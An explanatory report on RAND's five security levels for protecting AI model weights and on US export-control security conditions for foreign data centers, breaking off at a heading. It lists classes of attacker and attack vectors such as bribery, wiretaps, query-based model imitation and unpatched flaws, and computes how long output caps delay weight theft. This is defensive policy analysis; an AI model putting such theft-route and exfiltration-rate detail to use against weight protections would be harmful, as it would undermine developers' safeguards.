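# RAND's security levels for AI model weights and what they mean for data centers abroad

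## How RAND's five security levels are built

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until they hold nearly everything the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model on their own hardware, without the developer's filters, usage limits and monitoring. Many leading developers therefore keep the weights of their best models private ("closed weights").

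RAND, a US policy research institute, has published a scale for grading how well an organization protects model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and ties each one to the strongest attacker it should keep out. The report focuses on frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time.

Nevo and colleagues single out weights because a thief who takes them avoids almost the entire cost of building a model. Training takes processors, data and research, and reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens when they wrote (a token is about three-quarters of a word). Apart from computing power, the thief needs only the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit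 into, and might be able to work that out from the weights.

Weights are also easier to guard than most other parts of an AI system. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many staff need to know it. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial brokers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, and few people need to read them directly, so a defender has a fair chance of noticing or blocking a copy. Once a copy leaks, nobody can recall it. Nevo and colleagues count at least one leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

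Model weights have to be where the chips are, so a US developer that serves customers from a data center abroad keeps a copy there, within reach of the host state's police, courts and intelligence services. US export rules have set security conditions for some of these facilities. Comparing those conditions with RAND's levels requires knowing what protection each level is meant to provide, which follows from how RAND's researchers built the scale.

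### Five classes of attack operation

The scale starts with what attackers can do. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts: six national security officials, six prominent figures from the security industry, fourteen senior employees of frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. With their help, the researchers sorted attack operations into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5. Each class includes all the capabilities of the classes below it.

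| Class | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hacking | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2 | Opportunistic professional hacking | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Organized cybercrime, industrial espionage, insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for insiders, access to the organization |
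| OC4 | Standard work of leading state-sponsored groups | 100, from several professions | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority work of the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The OC classes describe operations, and one actor can carry out operations in several classes. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Untargeted attacks by a skilled criminal group fall into OC2 or even OC1. How much protection a data center needs therefore depends on both who might attack it and how badly they want what it holds.

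Insiders are an awkward fit for OC3, which also covers crime syndicates. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate but already has a login. Nevo and colleagues group the two because a robust defense against either takes a similar investment, even though the measures only partly overlap.

### Attack vectors and their scores

The researchers then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover conventional digital intrusion: running unauthorized code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing the main security system, such as by finding a forgotten backup. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as imitating a model by sending it enormous numbers of queries. The other four are unusual routes into data or networks (such as wiretaps), unauthorized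 physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planted job candidates.

An attack vector was listed if there was evidence of its real use, if most of the experts who commented on it judged it new but likely, or if several experts said it had been used out of public view. The length of the list matters because an attacker may need only one opening, such as a bribed technician at an organization with excellent software security.

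The researchers scored the feasibility of every attack vector for every class of attacker from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means an estimated chance of success of up to 20 percent, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 percent. The scores apply to a single operation against an average technology company with ordinary, widely available security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker materially closer to the weights, even if it doesn't obtain them.

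The scores are expert judgments, and some are uncertain. Experts gave estimates, saw the tentative results, commented again, and in some cases debated them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors. Nevo and colleagues describe the published figure as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, and they discarded claims that known cases contradicted. Experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two state-level classes. They also agreed more about digital intrusion than about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, which makes the scores less helpful for assessing a data center abroad.

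A score of 1 does not guarantee safety either. If an attack has a 10 percent chance of working, which is well within the range for a 1, ten independent attempts would give the attackers about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

### From scores to levels

Each security level has a benchmark, a list of measures that the researchers estimate to be the minimum for that level. A measure against a given attack vector first appears in the benchmark for the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1 on that vector.

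| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defense enters at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | SL4 |
| Exploiting software flaws that already have a patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |

An armed break-in involves trained people who are prepared to drug or attack the guards. This attack first scores above 1 at OC4, so the specific defense against it is part of SL4. At that level, human guards and digital systems together must stop any one or two people from reaching the machines without further approval. Only SL5 includes armed guards, and there the attacker's score jumps to 4.

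Even an amateur attacker scores 3 at exploiting old software flaws, because free and commercial tools probe for known weaknesses automatically. The SL1 benchmark therefore calls for updating devices within two weeks of a patch's release, or within a month in difficult cases. By SL3, the limit for critical fixes is two days on personal devices and seven on production systems. Once a security level covers an attack vector, the higher levels cover it too, with stricter defenses against more capable attackers.

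Some of the individual scores are debatable. Nevo and colleagues cite a raid on a Chicago data facility as their real example of an armed break-in. The attackers incapacitated a guard and stole server equipment, in the facility's fourth break-in in two years. That looks like ordinary robbery, which seems hard to reconcile with a score of 1 for organized crime.

Across all 38 rows of published scores, the rule adds ten attack vectors at SL1, five at SL2, fourteen at SL3, eight at SL4 and one at SL5, military takeover of the facility. The fourteen added at SL3 include bribery, extortion, wiretaps and direct physical access to the servers. SL4 and SL5 are much harder to achieve mostly because more capable attackers are more likely to succeed with the vectors already counted at lower levels.

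The benchmarks do not always follow the rule. Direct physical access scores 1, 1, 3, 3 and 4, so the rule would put the first defense against it at SL3, but the benchmarks for lower levels already include guarded data centers. Nevo and colleagues revised the benchmarks over several rounds with their experts, partly so that one layer of defense would still hold if another failed.

The levels themselves have short definitions, and the wording is graded:

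- **SL1:** a system that "can likely thwart amateur attempts" (OC1).
- **SL2:** a system that "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts", where the attacker makes a moderate effort or has no particular target (OC2).
- **SL3:** a system that "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" (OC3).
- **SL4:** a system that "can likely thwart most standard operations" of the institutions that lead the world in cyber capability (OC4).
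- **SL5:** a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the operations to which the very best of those institutions give top priority (OC5).

At SL5 "likely" has gone. What remains is a claim that a reasonable person could make, about most operations.

The scores assume a target that already has SL1 protections, and an amateur still has a 40 to 60 percent chance of making progress against it through an unpatched flaw. SL1 can "likely thwart" amateurs only in the sense that this progress usually falls short of theft. The researchers consider SL1 unreliable against all but the most trivial attackers.

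The experts disagreed fundamentally about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A claim that a data center "meets SL4" therefore has much less expert agreement behind it than a claim that it meets SL2.

### What the levels leave out

Nevo and colleagues cover only the theft, copying or mimicry of closed weights. They include attempts to copy a model by querying it, but not sabotage or other misuse through its legitimate interface. The scale doesn't apply to openly published models, since guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing. Chip smuggling is also a separate problem. A data center could protect weights very well and still pass its chips to a forbidden buyer, or rent a model to a customer whom the US government wants to exclude.

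The most important limit for facilities abroad concerns the host state, because most of the analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign government that steals in secret. Nevo and colleagues warn that weights will be significantly harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a record of using state power for cyber or physical operations within their own borders.

Military takeover scores 1 for every class up to OC4 and only 2 for OC5, and the researchers note that such an attack carries enormous costs and would probably provoke retaliation. But one of their examples is Myanmar, where on the day of the 2021 coup the military sent armed soldiers into data centers across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. An army acting at home does not have to cross a border or fear the same response, so a score that assumes a foreign attacker is a poor guide to that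 risk.

The researchers say their benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and they expect the benchmarks to need correction over time. An organization may achieve the same protection by other means. They also don't specify which model needs which level. In their view, that depends on what the model can do, whether its abilities threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether comparable abilities are already available elsewhere. A government that wrote "SL4" into a license condition would have to supply both a test for meeting that level and a reason for choosing it.

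### The extension to algorithmic insights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, July 2026) extends the same method from weights to the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It keeps the five classes of attacker, identifies 44 attack vectors with the help of 20 experts, and defines five parallel "insight security levels". Like the earlier report, it leaves organizations to decide what deserves protection.

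Insights are harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some of the most valuable are small. Workshop participants told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Limits on how much data can leave a server help prevent the theft of a terabyte-sized file, but they can't stop a leak through conversation. Several of the new attack vectors are low-tech, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder or coaxing information out of an employee.

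Stolen weights and stolen training methods also benefit a thief differently. Weights provide a working model at once, whereas a training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but can then improve every model they build afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider certain insights more strategically valuable, in some respects, than any single model. Access to weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to produce them, so a data center that loses the weights may also lose some of the know-how.

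## What each level demands of a data center

RAND's benchmarks are cumulative, so an organization at SL4 also meets those for SL1 to SL3. The table shows the measures from Nevo and colleagues that matter most for a data center and its staff. An independent layer is a defense that should hold even if every other defense fails.

| Level | Building | Hardware and network | Staff | Independent layers |
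|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Standard cloud data center | Encrypted weights, access logs | Security training for new employees | Not specified |
| SL2 | Guards, visitor log | Weights on servers only, physical security keys for login | Responders on call at all hours | Not specified |
| SL3 | Two locked or staffed entrances on every route, frequent sweeps for intruders and hidden devices | Dedicated machines, restricted software interfaces | Background checks, security team of at least 24 people or 5 percent of headcount, whichever is larger | Two |
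| SL4 | Separate room, no phones nearby | Hardware cap on output, confidential computing | Security team of about 100, at least ten with experience of state-level attackers | Four |
| SL5 | Armed guards, weekly device inspections | Fully isolated network or sealed special-purpose devices | Nobody alone with the system, physical protection for key staff | Eight |

### From ordinary hosting to restricted access

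A standard cloud provider already meets the physical requirements of SL1 and SL2. The other requirements are mostly good commercial practice, such as encryption, two-factor login and, at SL2, a simulated attack by an outside firm. Nevo and colleagues advise organizations at SL1 to buy established security products rather than build their own, because home-made products are more likely to add flaws than to fix them.

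SL2 also restricts copies of the weights. Researchers can no longer keep them on a laptop, and the organization must either block copies that break its rules or search for them regularly. Neither SL1 nor SL2 covers insiders, although Nevo and colleagues rank them among the biggest risks for an SL2 system.

SL3 assumes that the attacker may already be inside, as an employee or as someone using an employee's account. Even authorized staff therefore lose the ability to read the weights directly. They work in one of three ways:

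- through software that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, which might accept text and return only the model's answer;
- by running any code they like next to the weights, with a strict limit on how much data can come out;
- in a room whose computers have no outside connection and into which nobody may carry electronic storage.

The benchmark allows 100 people output-limited access, 50 people access to the isolated room, and 20 people the ability to copy the weights. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve setting up a copy in a new data center. No outside service may access the weights, which matters for a developer that rents space in someone else's facility.

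SL3 is already inconvenient. Popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work internally don't meet its requirements, because they give full access to the weights.

### How an output limit slows a theft

Model weights are much larger than the answers a model produces, so a low-bandwidth connection can carry useful answers and still make copying the weights impractical. The minimum time to steal the weights over that connection is their size divided by the maximum output rate.

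One of RAND's examples for SL3 is a server that can send out 400 kilobytes an hour. For a model of one terabyte (a million million bytes), the sum is:

1 terabyte ÷ 400 kilobytes per hour = 2.5 million hours, or about 285 years.

A thief may not need the whole file, because models still work fairly well with each weight rounded to 4 bits, and part of a model might be dangerous by itself. Nevo and colleagues therefore advise defenders to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are. The table applies their suggested caps to an illustrative one-terabyte model, with and without that reduction.

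| Cap | Time to take 1 terabyte | Time to take 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| SL3: 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 29 years |
| SL3: one researcher's quota of 1 gigabyte a month | 83 years | 8 years |
| SL3: 50 such researchers working together | 20 months | 2 months |
| SL4: 5 percent of the weights a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5: 50 gigabytes a month | 20 months | 2 months |

An SL5 organization has to respect both the SL4 cap and the SL5 cap, which looks weaker but covers different things. The SL4 cap applies to network connections and grows with the model. The SL5 cap is a fixed limit on everything that leaves the isolated network, including discs and paper, and several people must approve each transfer.

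The shorter times show that a cap mainly gives someone time to notice. Two years is a long time for a criminal gang, but RAND's top class of attackers can spend years on one operation.

The cap also restricts paying customers. Five percent of one terabyte a year comes to about 1.6 kilobytes a second. At an assumed four bytes per token, that is roughly 400 tokens a second, enough for eight users at 50 tokens a second each. A developer could run many protected setups, each with its own copy of the weights and its own cap, but a thief who got into several could take a different part of the weights from each.

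This helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed so sharply about rate limits. Some called them extremely useful and said they needn't interfere with legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and severely harmful to that work. The effectiveness of rate limits also depends on dangerous models staying large.

### What SL4 and SL5 add

At SL4, the organization no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. Every connection between the weights and the outside passes through a simple special-purpose chip that can't run arbitrary code. Nevo and colleagues suspect that standard cloud services can't isolate the weights well enough, although a more customized service might.

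SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted and isolated while processing it. To protect weights, the hardware must resist physical attack, keep the decryption key inside the protected area, and run only audited code that outputs nothing except the model's response. In 2024, the versions available for AI chips did not protect against physical attack, but the experts still agreed overwhelmingly that the technology was the right next step.

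Other SL4 measures apply outside the machine room. The organization vets its investors and implements controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest baseline for cloud services handling its unclassified data, though it doesn't need the certificate. People with direct access to the weights join a reliability program comparable to the one for US nuclear weapons personnel. Changes to the code that protects the weights take effect only after at least 24 hours, so that colleagues have time to block a malicious one.

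SL5 requires protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category of highly classified US intelligence. All software must come from inside the organization or from an exceptionally reliable source, such as the national security community, and hardware faces similar limits. Security takes priority over keeping the service running, so staff may not plug in an outside device even to repair a critical system that has failed.

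At SL5, the weights stay either on a completely isolated network or inside sealed devices that can run and adjust the model but cannot output the weights. Similar devices already protect the master keys that secure websites rely on. Nevo and colleagues expected all SL5 models in regular use to run on such devices, but they knew of none built for AI.

RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to roughly the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Better interfaces would ease the conflict by letting researchers do their work without direct access to the weights.

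### Whether SL5 is attainable

Nevo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. People disagree publicly about whether it will ever be possible.

A commenter on *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that developers would need SL5 once AI made AI research ten times faster. The commenter expected a "huge scramble" because developers were not on track, and took SL5 to mean an 80 to 90 percent chance that one of China's three highest-priority cyber operations would fail to steal the weights within two years.

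Another commenter, jbash, who described past work in formal security, replied that nobody could protect a file in active use that well. In jbash's view, RAND's list omits many standard espionage techniques, and no company would accept the isolation and supplier rules. The commenter argued that organizations asking for high assurance tend to reject the only measures that would provide it, then adopt a weak substitute and call it equivalent. Because jbash thought security strong enough to work would more or less shut the developer down, jbash leaned towards preparing for the consequences of theft.

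Part of this dispute concerns a stricter test than RAND's, since a system could meet RAND's definition of SL5 without giving 80 percent protection over two years. The objection about adoption is harder to answer because it depends on what companies will tolerate.

In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) accepted much of the difficulty but drew the opposite conclusion. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together AI developers, data center operators and government specialists. Thiergart said that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, that many key engineers are not US citizens, and that strict compartmentalization would reduce productivity too much. But Thiergart also said that strong security would make attacks much more expensive and give defenders more time. Thiergart suggested that governments reward higher security levels with cheaper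 power or exemptions from building rules.

### The SL5 Standard

The task force published a first draft of its requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. Its goal is to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could then switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft is a set of additions to SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

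They begin with buildings and hardware because those take longest. A company can't easily turn a finished data center into a shielded one, and chip designers have to include security features before a design goes to manufacturing. The main requirements are:

- **Building:** rooms that follow US specifications for handling classified intelligence, with shielding against leaked radio signals, no windows unless safety codes demand them, and interlocking double doors at every entrance.
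- **Network:** no connection to outside networks. Inside the isolated network, the weights sit in "weight enclaves", each confined to one facility, with a hardware limit on outgoing data.
- **Chips:** AI processors that can keep the host computer out of their memory, encrypt traffic between chips, run only signed code and resist tampering.
- **Staff:** five levels of vetting. Only people at the top level may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and two must be present at all times.

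The design mostly avoids the conflict between limiting output and serving customers, because it covers only development, training and internal use. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most valuable models to get their value increasingly from automating research inside the company. A data center abroad built to serve the public would need another way to resolve the conflict.

Several gaps remain. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the main processor, and that commercial chip makers do not plan for physical attacks. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help, and the draft leaves open how to screen non-US citizens and staff in international offices. The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify its facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues call it an open question whether that gives meaningful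 assurance.

Training one model across several sites may also be impractical, because enclaves cannot connect directly over a network and any transfer above the output limit has to travel on encrypted physical media.

### Government work and gaps in older standards

NIST is developing its own guidance. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), published in July as draft SP 800-239, analyzes threats to the computing environment of an AI data center, including storage, management systems and outside access. It leaves the building, power and cooling, supply chain and staff to a related project. A facility could therefore follow the draft closely and still lack much of what separates SL3 from SL5.

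According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft's proposals include continuous verification of users and devices, confidential computing, and human approval for critical steps such as putting a model into service. The draft is voluntary for private companies, but the firm notes that earlier NIST publications, including SP 800-53, became requirements for government contractors. Public comments closed on September 25, 2026.

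Older standards are a starting point, but they fit AI training poorly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used standards with the needs of a single-owner data center that trains frontier models. Many conventional defenses inspect traffic as it enters or leaves a facility, but a training cluster moves enormous volumes of data between its own chips, often too fast for normal monitoring. The standards also pay too little attention to checkpoints, which are saved so that training can resume after a failure and which give anyone who steals them a portable copy of the model. Outside classified settings, the standards rarely recommend enough protection against leaked electronic signals.

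The foundation, like the SL5 Task Force, recommends building on SP 800-53. Until someone fills these gaps, a certificate under an older standard is weak evidence that a site protects weights from a state attacker.

### What level developers have reached

As of May 2025, developers had not publicly stated their security levels. Thiergart, who works with these companies, offered a personal, informed guess that month that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, perhaps a few very advanced ones were starting on parts of SL4, and some were still much lower. That guess is more than a year old, so some developers may have advanced since.

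Developers' own safety frameworks are an imperfect substitute for an outside assessment. RAND intended its levels to fit policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which require stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. But a company can change its own policy. *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* criticized Anthropic for narrowing the security requirements of ASL-3, one of its internal safety levels, about a week before announcing that ASL-3 protections were in place. The new wording no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to systems that process the weights.

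Anthropic called the change minor, but Greenblatt doubted this. RAND's SL3 explicitly includes insider threats, so a company could meet the narrower ASL-3 wording and still fall short of SL3.

### AI-assisted hacking and the 2024 scores

RAND's attacker scores describe what was feasible in 2024, and Nevo and colleagues warned that some scores might change substantially. AI models have since become much better at hacking. Thiergart noted that in May 2025 someone used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system. Thiergart said this had until then been considered relatively hard for a model.

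Some of the 2024 scores are probably too low, especially for less skilled attackers. RAND defines its classes of attacker by people, time and money, and AI lets one person with a small budget do work that used to take a team. SL1 allows two weeks for installing updates, which seems long if an amateur can turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack within days. The two independent layers of defense at SL3 may also be too few if criminals can obtain unknown flaws as easily as states could in 2024. Defenders can use the same AI models to find and repair flaws, but this helps only if they install the repairs quickly.

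Better hacking software affects some security levels more than others. It doesn't help an attacker get past an armed guard or send more data through a cable than the cable can carry, so the physical barriers and hardware limits of SL4 and SL5 should hold up better than defenses that rely on attackers lacking skill.

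## What US export rules have required of foreign facilities

No law requires a data center to meet any of RAND's security levels. However, US export rules can require security measures at foreign data centers, because operators around the world need American AI chips and the US government can attach conditions to their sale.

### How a chip license carries security terms

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Its authority covers AI chips made in the United States and many made elsewhere with American technology. When a chip needs a license, BIS can attach conditions to the sale, such as limits on who may enter the data center or rent the chips. These conditions still apply after delivery. Buyers usually need permission to transfer the chips to anyone else, and those that break the terms may be denied the next generation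 of chips.

Lennart Heim's RAND analysis, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), describes how the US government tried to use computing power as leverage to shape the spread of AI. According to *Silent Saboteurs*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricts exports to the whole world, then offers exemptions to data center operators that accept strict requirements.

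This leverage works on operators that want to keep buying. It can't undo the theft of model weights, so the security conditions have to prevent theft.

### The Validated End User program

Licensing every shipment separately is slow for a data center that needs tens of thousands of chips. In October 2024, BIS created the Data Center Validated End User program, which approves an operator once and lets exporters ship to that operator's approved sites without further licenses. The rule that created the program, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), published in the Federal Register, excluded countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

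Applicants had to describe their physical security, staff access, network design, suppliers and plans for handling incidents. They also had to list current and potential customers and explain how much computing power each type of use required. The Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments reviewed applications together and considered, among other factors, whether the host government had given assurances about safe use. Approved operators had to accept on-site reviews by US officials and report twice a year on their chips and customers.

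The program had no fixed security standard. BIS tailored the conditions to the risks of each case, so two approved data centers could have quite different terms, and the program as a whole does not correspond to any one RAND level. It also covered chips and other equipment, not model weights.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration went much further in January 2025, a week before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but eased that requirement depending on the country and the buyer.

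The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally get chips without individual licenses. The bottom tier consisted of embargoed countries and Macau, where the existing near-ban stayed in place. All other countries were in the middle tier, including the Gulf states and most members of the European Union.

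BIS set the limits for the middle tier in "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's computing power. The approximate chip counts below are those limits divided by roughly 15,800, the score of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Most buyers outside embargoed countries | 1,700 H100s per buyer per year |
| Ordinary license | Buyers in a middle-tier country | 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, or up to double with assurances from its government |
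| National Validated End User | Approved operators, including those based in the middle tier | 40,000 H100s per company in each country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |
| Universal Validated End User | Approved operators based in the top tier | 25 percent of the company's AI computing power outside the top tier, and 7 percent in any one country there |

BIS set the limits for national operators to keep their clusters about 12 months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. Universal operators needed only one authorization to build around the world. US companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

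The rule also controlled model weights for the first time, under a new export control entry, ECCN 4E091. The entry covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. It exempted published weights, as well as closed models less capable than the best published one, because anyone could already get a better model without stealing it. It also applied to models trained abroad if their developers had used chips subject to US rules.

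BIS would normally refuse a license to export these weights outside the top tier. It reasoned that a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything the model can do. But BIS accepted that US developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, so it let companies based in the top tier keep controlled weights at sites in the middle tier if the sites met a list of security conditions. Training such a model there still required separate permission.

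This gave companies from the top tier a large advantage, which Heim calls one of the rule's strategic effects. An Emirati company could get approval for many chips, but it could hold controlled weights without a license only if a company from the top tier owned or operated the site. The rule in effect treated the operator's nationality as a security measure. US authorities can more easily inspect and punish a US operator, but that operator still works on the host state's territory.

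### The security conditions beside RAND's benchmarks

The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the conditions for approved operators in guidelines attached to the rule. Neither the guidelines nor the rule's explanatory preamble mentions RAND. The table compares the main conditions with the benchmarks that Nevo and colleagues published eight months earlier.

| Area | AI Diffusion Rule | Nearest RAND level | Main difference |
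|---|---|---|---|
| General controls | Controls consistent with FedRAMP High, plus nine others | SL4 | The rule required a yearly outside audit, while RAND asks for no certificate |
| Machines | Weights on devices that no other organization uses | SL3 | Little |
| Connections | Monitored output limits, and a narrow interface wherever the weights could leave within six months | SL3 | Much looser limits |
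| Processing | No explicit requirement for confidential computing | Below SL4 | SL4 requires it |
| Building | No windows in server areas, guards at all hours, patrols or perimeter sensors with a 15-minute response | SL2 to SL3 | No explicit sweeps for hidden devices |
| Staff | Vetting plan for everyone with access, insider-threat program | SL3 | No maximum number of people with access to the weights, no minimum size for the security team |
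| Owners | No control or influence from embargoed countries | SL4 | RAND's vetting of investors is not limited to those countries |
| Suppliers | No dependence on advanced chips or network equipment from companies based in embargoed countries, secure shipping | Below SL5 | Ordinary commercial software allowed |

The conditions come nearest to SL3, with a few measures from SL4. The comparison is approximate because FedRAMP High adds several hundred controls that the guidelines don't list. The guidelines also included three sections of the Defense Department's construction rules for rooms that handle classified intelligence.

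Like RAND's SL3, the rule allowed either a restricted interface or a limit on output. An interface fast enough to leak the weights within six months had to be a narrow one, such as one that only answered prompts. A slower interface could be more flexible.

Six months is a weak test by RAND's standards. For a one-terabyte model, it allows a flexible interface to send out almost 230 megabytes an hour, about 570 times the cap in RAND's SL3 example. Applying RAND's tenfold safety margin, which accounts for smaller copies of a model, reduces the six months to 18 days. Operators also had to limit each interface to the rate its legitimate purpose required. That rate could have been much lower, though a busy public service needs a lot of output.

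The rule let a prompt-and-answer service run at full speed as long as the operator had secured the interface against attempts to extract the model. This looser approach suits a data center with many customers, which would be hard to run under RAND's SL4 cap, but the model's safety then depends on the software having no flaws that a skilled attacker could find.

Another weakness is that the staff conditions did not exclude former employees of the host state's intelligence service, though the general insider-threat program might catch such a person. The rule was plainly written with China in mind. It excluded people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country, and required extra vetting for people who had worked for companies based there.

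Other requirements did concern the host state. Operators needed procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips", a risk that RAND's scale mostly leaves out, though a company's written procedures would not stop soldiers from taking the chips. National operators could qualify only if their government had an arrangement with the United States, and BIS could withdraw their status if either government ended it. This gave the host government a reason not to seize the chips.

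BIS wanted to keep frontier models away from China and other embargoed countries, some of which can mount OC4 and OC5 operations. A site that met every condition would have been a much harder target than an ordinary data center. The conditions' main shortfall was that, by RAND's estimates, such a site still could not be relied on to stop a determined state.

The rule was stronger on verification. BIS required a yearly assessment by an outside firm that was accredited under FedRAMP and had already certified a cloud provider at the High level. Operators also had to keep records for five years and open their facilities to BIS auditors. The yearly outside checks may make the rule's conditions more useful than stricter ones that companies certify themselves.

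### The dispute over tiers

Critics mostly attacked the ranking of countries and the limits on chips. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Barath Harithas (2025) warned that middle-tier countries might reject American terms and chart a "Third Way", building on Chinese technology or on openly published models, which come with no security conditions. Rhodium Group criticized the rule for splitting the European Union's internal market and expected some of the chip limits to become obsolete.

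The rule's supporters could partly answer such criticism by pointing out that small orders could go ahead without a license, published models stayed free of controls, and customers outside the embargoed countries could still use American models over the internet. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) endorsed the rule's security aims in April 2025 and warned that even a short pause in controls could lead to stockpiling and smuggling. It also acknowledged that the rule's complexity had caused substantial concern among US partners.

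These concessions help a hospital or a university more than they help a government that wants a national AI industry, the kind of buyer that would reach the country limits. Harithas's objection is therefore strong against those limits, but it is weaker against the security conditions, since BIS could have dropped the limits and kept the conditions for anyone who stored frontier weights. Heim also presents US leadership, security and wide access to AI as aims of the rule that seem to compete. The subtitle of Heim's paper leaves open whether export controls can create a US-led AI ecosystem.

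Neither side's view was tested in practice, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Most of the rule required compliance from May 15 of that year, but the main security conditions had a later deadline of January 15, 2026, so no operator ever had to meet them.

### From a public list to private terms

The administration promised a replacement but did not issue one for a year and a half. In the meantime, the old text remained in the regulations. CustomsMobile's online copy of *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* still included the security guidelines in August 2026, though companies had no clear reason to comply with them.

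The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank, warned in May 2025 against replacing the framework with separate deals. It expected that the government would lack the staff to handle the dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions required. It thought this would lead either to lopsided deals that gave away valuable technology or to an accidental halt to exports.

Another drawback is that the Commerce Department did not publish the conditions of the largest known approvals. In November 2025 it authorized chip exports to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, a state-backed company in Saudi Arabia, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The announced ceiling, equivalent to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, appears to apply to each company rather than to the two together.

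Those requirements might be stricter than the AI Diffusion Rule's or much weaker. Outsiders can't compare them with RAND's levels, and a developer considering storing weights at one of these sites would have to learn the terms privately. Secrecy may keep some useful details from attackers, but the government could publish the general standard without revealing how a particular building meets it.

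On May 31, BIS clarified an older rule in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirmed that companies based in embargoed countries need a license for advanced chips even at their sites in other countries. An analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), traces the requirement to November 2023 and attributes the confusion about it to the retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule.

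### The November 2026 rule

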